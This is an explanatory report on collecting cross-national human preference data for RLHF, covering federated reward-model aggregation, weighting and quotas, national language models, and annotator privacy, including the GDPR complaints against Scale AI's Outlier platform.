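In another version, the reward models never leave their countries. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) treat each country as one client. A central server sends out the main model's answers, and a small reward model in each country scores how well they match opinion there. Only the scores go back to the server, which combines them to train the main model.

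The rule for combining the scores can change the result. Suppose three countries give answer X scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and all three give answer Y 0.6. Averaging favors X, by 0.7 to 0.6. Comparing each answer's lowest score favors Y, by 0.6 to 0.3. Whoever runs the server chooses the rule, even if every country controls its own data.

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) proposes a compromise that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly so far. Under its formula, a country with a running score of 0.7 gets about 2.7 times the weight of a country with a score of 0.8. This improved results for the worst-served group by up to 28% over plain averaging. In most tests, it also gave better overall results than considering only that group.

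Their experiments are a long way from a working chatbot. The main models had at most 3 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice survey questions, such as whether Germany has too much influence in the EU. The countries' scores were based on another model's predictions of national opinion, so nobody in those countries judged the answers.

#### What can still leak

In federated learning, the model updates that clients share can reveal the data behind them. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu and colleagues reconstructed images and text from such updates. A developer can add noise to the updates, which can reduce accuracy, or encrypt them so that the server sees only their total, which adds work. The European Data Protection Board has advised that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Sending a reward model from Frankfurt to California could therefore count as a transfer of personal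 data, while sending only its scores reveals much less.

Each country also needs computers that can run or train the model, and engineers to fix problems in data that their colleagues abroad can't see. This would be manageable with five data centers but hard for an annotation platform with freelancers in 40 countries. No developer seems to have disclosed using federated reward models to combine feedback across borders.

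### Quotas and weighting

A developer can control each country's influence either by setting recruitment quotas or by weighting the judgments afterwards. Suppose it has 900 annotators in country A and 100 in country B, and wants the two countries to have equal influence. If everyone judges the same number of answers, A supplies 90% of the judgments but should have 50% of the influence, so each judgment from A gets a weight of 50/90, or about 0.56. Each judgment from B gets a weight of 50/10, or 5, which is nine times the weight of a judgment from A.

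This makes the result less certain, because half of it now depends on 100 people. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

The weighted team therefore gives about as precise an answer as 360 annotators with equal weights. On a question that splits people evenly, the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to 5. If the developer had set quotas from the start, it could have matched this precision with 180 people in each country and paid 640 fewer annotators. Quotas can still cost more if people in B are hard to find or need software in their own language.

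If the developer recruited nobody in country C, weighting cannot help, because there are no judgments from C to weight. The developer could give C's share of the weight to annotators in a neighboring country, but that would be just a guess about what people in C prefer.

The same problem can occur within a country. Suppose only 10% of people in B have degrees, but all 100 annotators there do. If 70% of graduates and 40% of everyone else prefer answer X, then 43% of people in B prefer X, compared with 70% of the annotators. If the developer balances the countries by giving B half of the total weight, the result still overstates the overall preference for X by 13.5 points.

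*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) recommends borrowing methods from opinion surveys. A developer would first define the population it wants to represent, then set quotas for groups within it and recruit through several channels to reach people a single platform would miss. Weighting can correct smaller remaining imbalances. To apply the weights, the developer can multiply each comparison's effect on the reward model by its weight or, as Kim and colleagues did with their clients, draw evenly from each group during training.

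Developers still have to decide how much influence each country should have. Weighting countries equally would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, while weighting them by population would give India more than 2,000 times as much. A company might prefer to represent its current users, but that would give little weight to countries where few people use its product, perhaps because it works badly there.

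### Do national and regional models help local users?

Some governments have supported their own models, partly to serve languages that the large American developers cover less well. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority started ALLaM, which works in Arabic and English. In a 2024 paper, M Saiful Bari and colleagues reported leading scores on several Arabic tests and concluded that extensive training on human preferences can help a model outperform larger ones. HUMAIN, the state-backed company that now develops ALLaM, says hundreds of subject experts and evaluators contributed to a later version.

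The SEA-LION models, from the government-backed program AI Singapore, cover Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Filipino. Native speakers helped prepare the training examples and tests. AI Singapore built several versions from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama models, and these scored higher than the originals on regional tests.

These results suggest that the projects helped, but they don't show that local annotators were the reason. Both projects also trained their models on much more text in the local languages. That text alone could explain a higher score on an Arabic exam, and such a score doesn't show that people in Riyadh prefer the model's answers.

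Local people have helped expose what models lack. In 2024 a team that included AI Singapore researchers published Kalahi, a set of 150 questions about everyday situations in the Philippines that Filipinos helped write. Filipinos answered about 89% correctly, compared with 46% for the best model tested. That model is long out of date, and a test like this can reveal a gap without showing whether local feedback would close it.

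*CARE* is still the closest thing to a controlled test, although it didn't isolate the effect of the annotators' country. Neither national project seems to have published a test that does. SEA-LION's developers could run one by training one copy of a model on Indonesians' choices and another on Americans', then having Indonesian users compare the copies without knowing which is which.

### Annotators' own privacy

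To set quotas or weights, a developer needs to know where its annotators live, and perhaps their age and education. To check whether religion or politics affects their judgments, it would have to ask about those too. The GDPR gives special protection to data about ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. An annotator who answers no questions about herself may still reveal some of this through her choices, for example by consistently preferring one side's answers about abortion.

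Platforms also have a commercial reason to check who their annotators are. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. Stricter identity checks can deter this trade, but they require annotators to hand over more personal data.

#### The complaints about Outlier

On October 27, 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI on behalf of individual annotators on its Outlier platform, one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands and two in Austria. In noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, the privacy group puts the number of freelancers on the platform at more than 900,000. According to Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, it makes three main allegations:

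- Outlier let advertising and analytics companies, including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, track annotators while they worked.
- It put annotators through repeated face checks, run by the verification company Persona.
- It did not answer annotators who asked for copies of their own data.

The French complaint alleges that one tracking tool, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and keyboard input, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Scale AI calls the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It says that it discloses its practices, that they require annotators' consent, and that it needs such tools to prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people correctly. No regulator appears to have ruled yet.

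*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Outlier's policies allow it to keep identity documents, selfies and facial measurements for up to two years after an annotator's last contact with the platform. On some projects, a separate tool takes a screenshot about once a minute, which can include other browser tabs and private messages. Scale AI deletes most of these screenshots after seven days, but automated checks of them can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay.

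Annotators can refuse the screenshots, but then they can't do paid work on projects that require them, so it's doubtful that agreeing would count as free consent under the GDPR. In its notice about this tool, Scale AI claims a legitimate interest rather than relying on consent. The notice covers only screen monitoring, so it doesn't settle whether the trackers or the face checks are lawful.

The trackers could also affect users' privacy. Researchers who examined them described activity records that could be turned into a replay of a work session. If an annotator had a user's conversation open during the session, the replay might include it, though this is an inference and the published accounts don't report that it happened. A developer that keeps conversations on a server in Frankfurt could still lose control of them through software that monitors the annotator.

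The case may also affect where Outlier hires. Scale AI has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead, and the four national authorities could reach different decisions. If one authority banned the face checks, Outlier might verify people in that country another way or hire fewer of them.

#### Collecting less

A developer rarely needs to know an annotator's name to balance its data. A platform could verify where she lives, delete the identity document and give the developer only a random code and a country. If a study needs to know her religion or politics, an independent research group could hold those answers and return only totals or weights. These steps would reduce the risk but not remove it, since the platform would still know whom it pays, and someone could identify an annotator with an unusual background from a few facts.

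### What a public record of annotators would contain

A useful record would show how much each country contributed as well as how many people worked there. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 900 | 100 |
| Comparisons | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| Share of the country's comparisons from its ten busiest annotators | 5% | 60% |
| How the platform checked location | Identity document | Internet address only |

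A headcount by country would not have shown that Country B, with a tenth of the annotators, supplied a quarter of the comparisons. It also would not have shown that ten people there supplied 18,000 comparisons, or 15% of the whole dataset, or that the platform checked only their internet addresses, so some of them may live elsewhere.

The developer would publish separate figures for fine-tuning data, preference data and scoring guides. It would also report the languages of the prompts and answers, who wrote the prompts, which companies supplied the annotators, the range of pay, and how many candidates in each country passed the qualification test. Outsiders would need the instructions, the weights and the rules for handling disagreements to interpret the judgments, and would need to know how much of the feedback came from AI and which model gave it.

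Research datasets could go further and include each annotator's choices under a random code. Xu and colleagues point out that Nvidia first released only average scores for its HelpSteer2 dataset and later added the individual ones. They cite an analysis of HelpSteer2 and another dataset, which found that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples and that fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were plain mistakes. Average scores would hide most of these differences of opinion.

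Publishing individual choices makes people easier to identify, so the developer would have to leave out some personal details. If only three annotators live in a country, the developer could report them as part of a larger region. It could also let approved researchers study sensitive details on a secure server and publish only the totals. Developers of major models publish far less than any of this. According to research that Xu and colleagues cite, they virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022.
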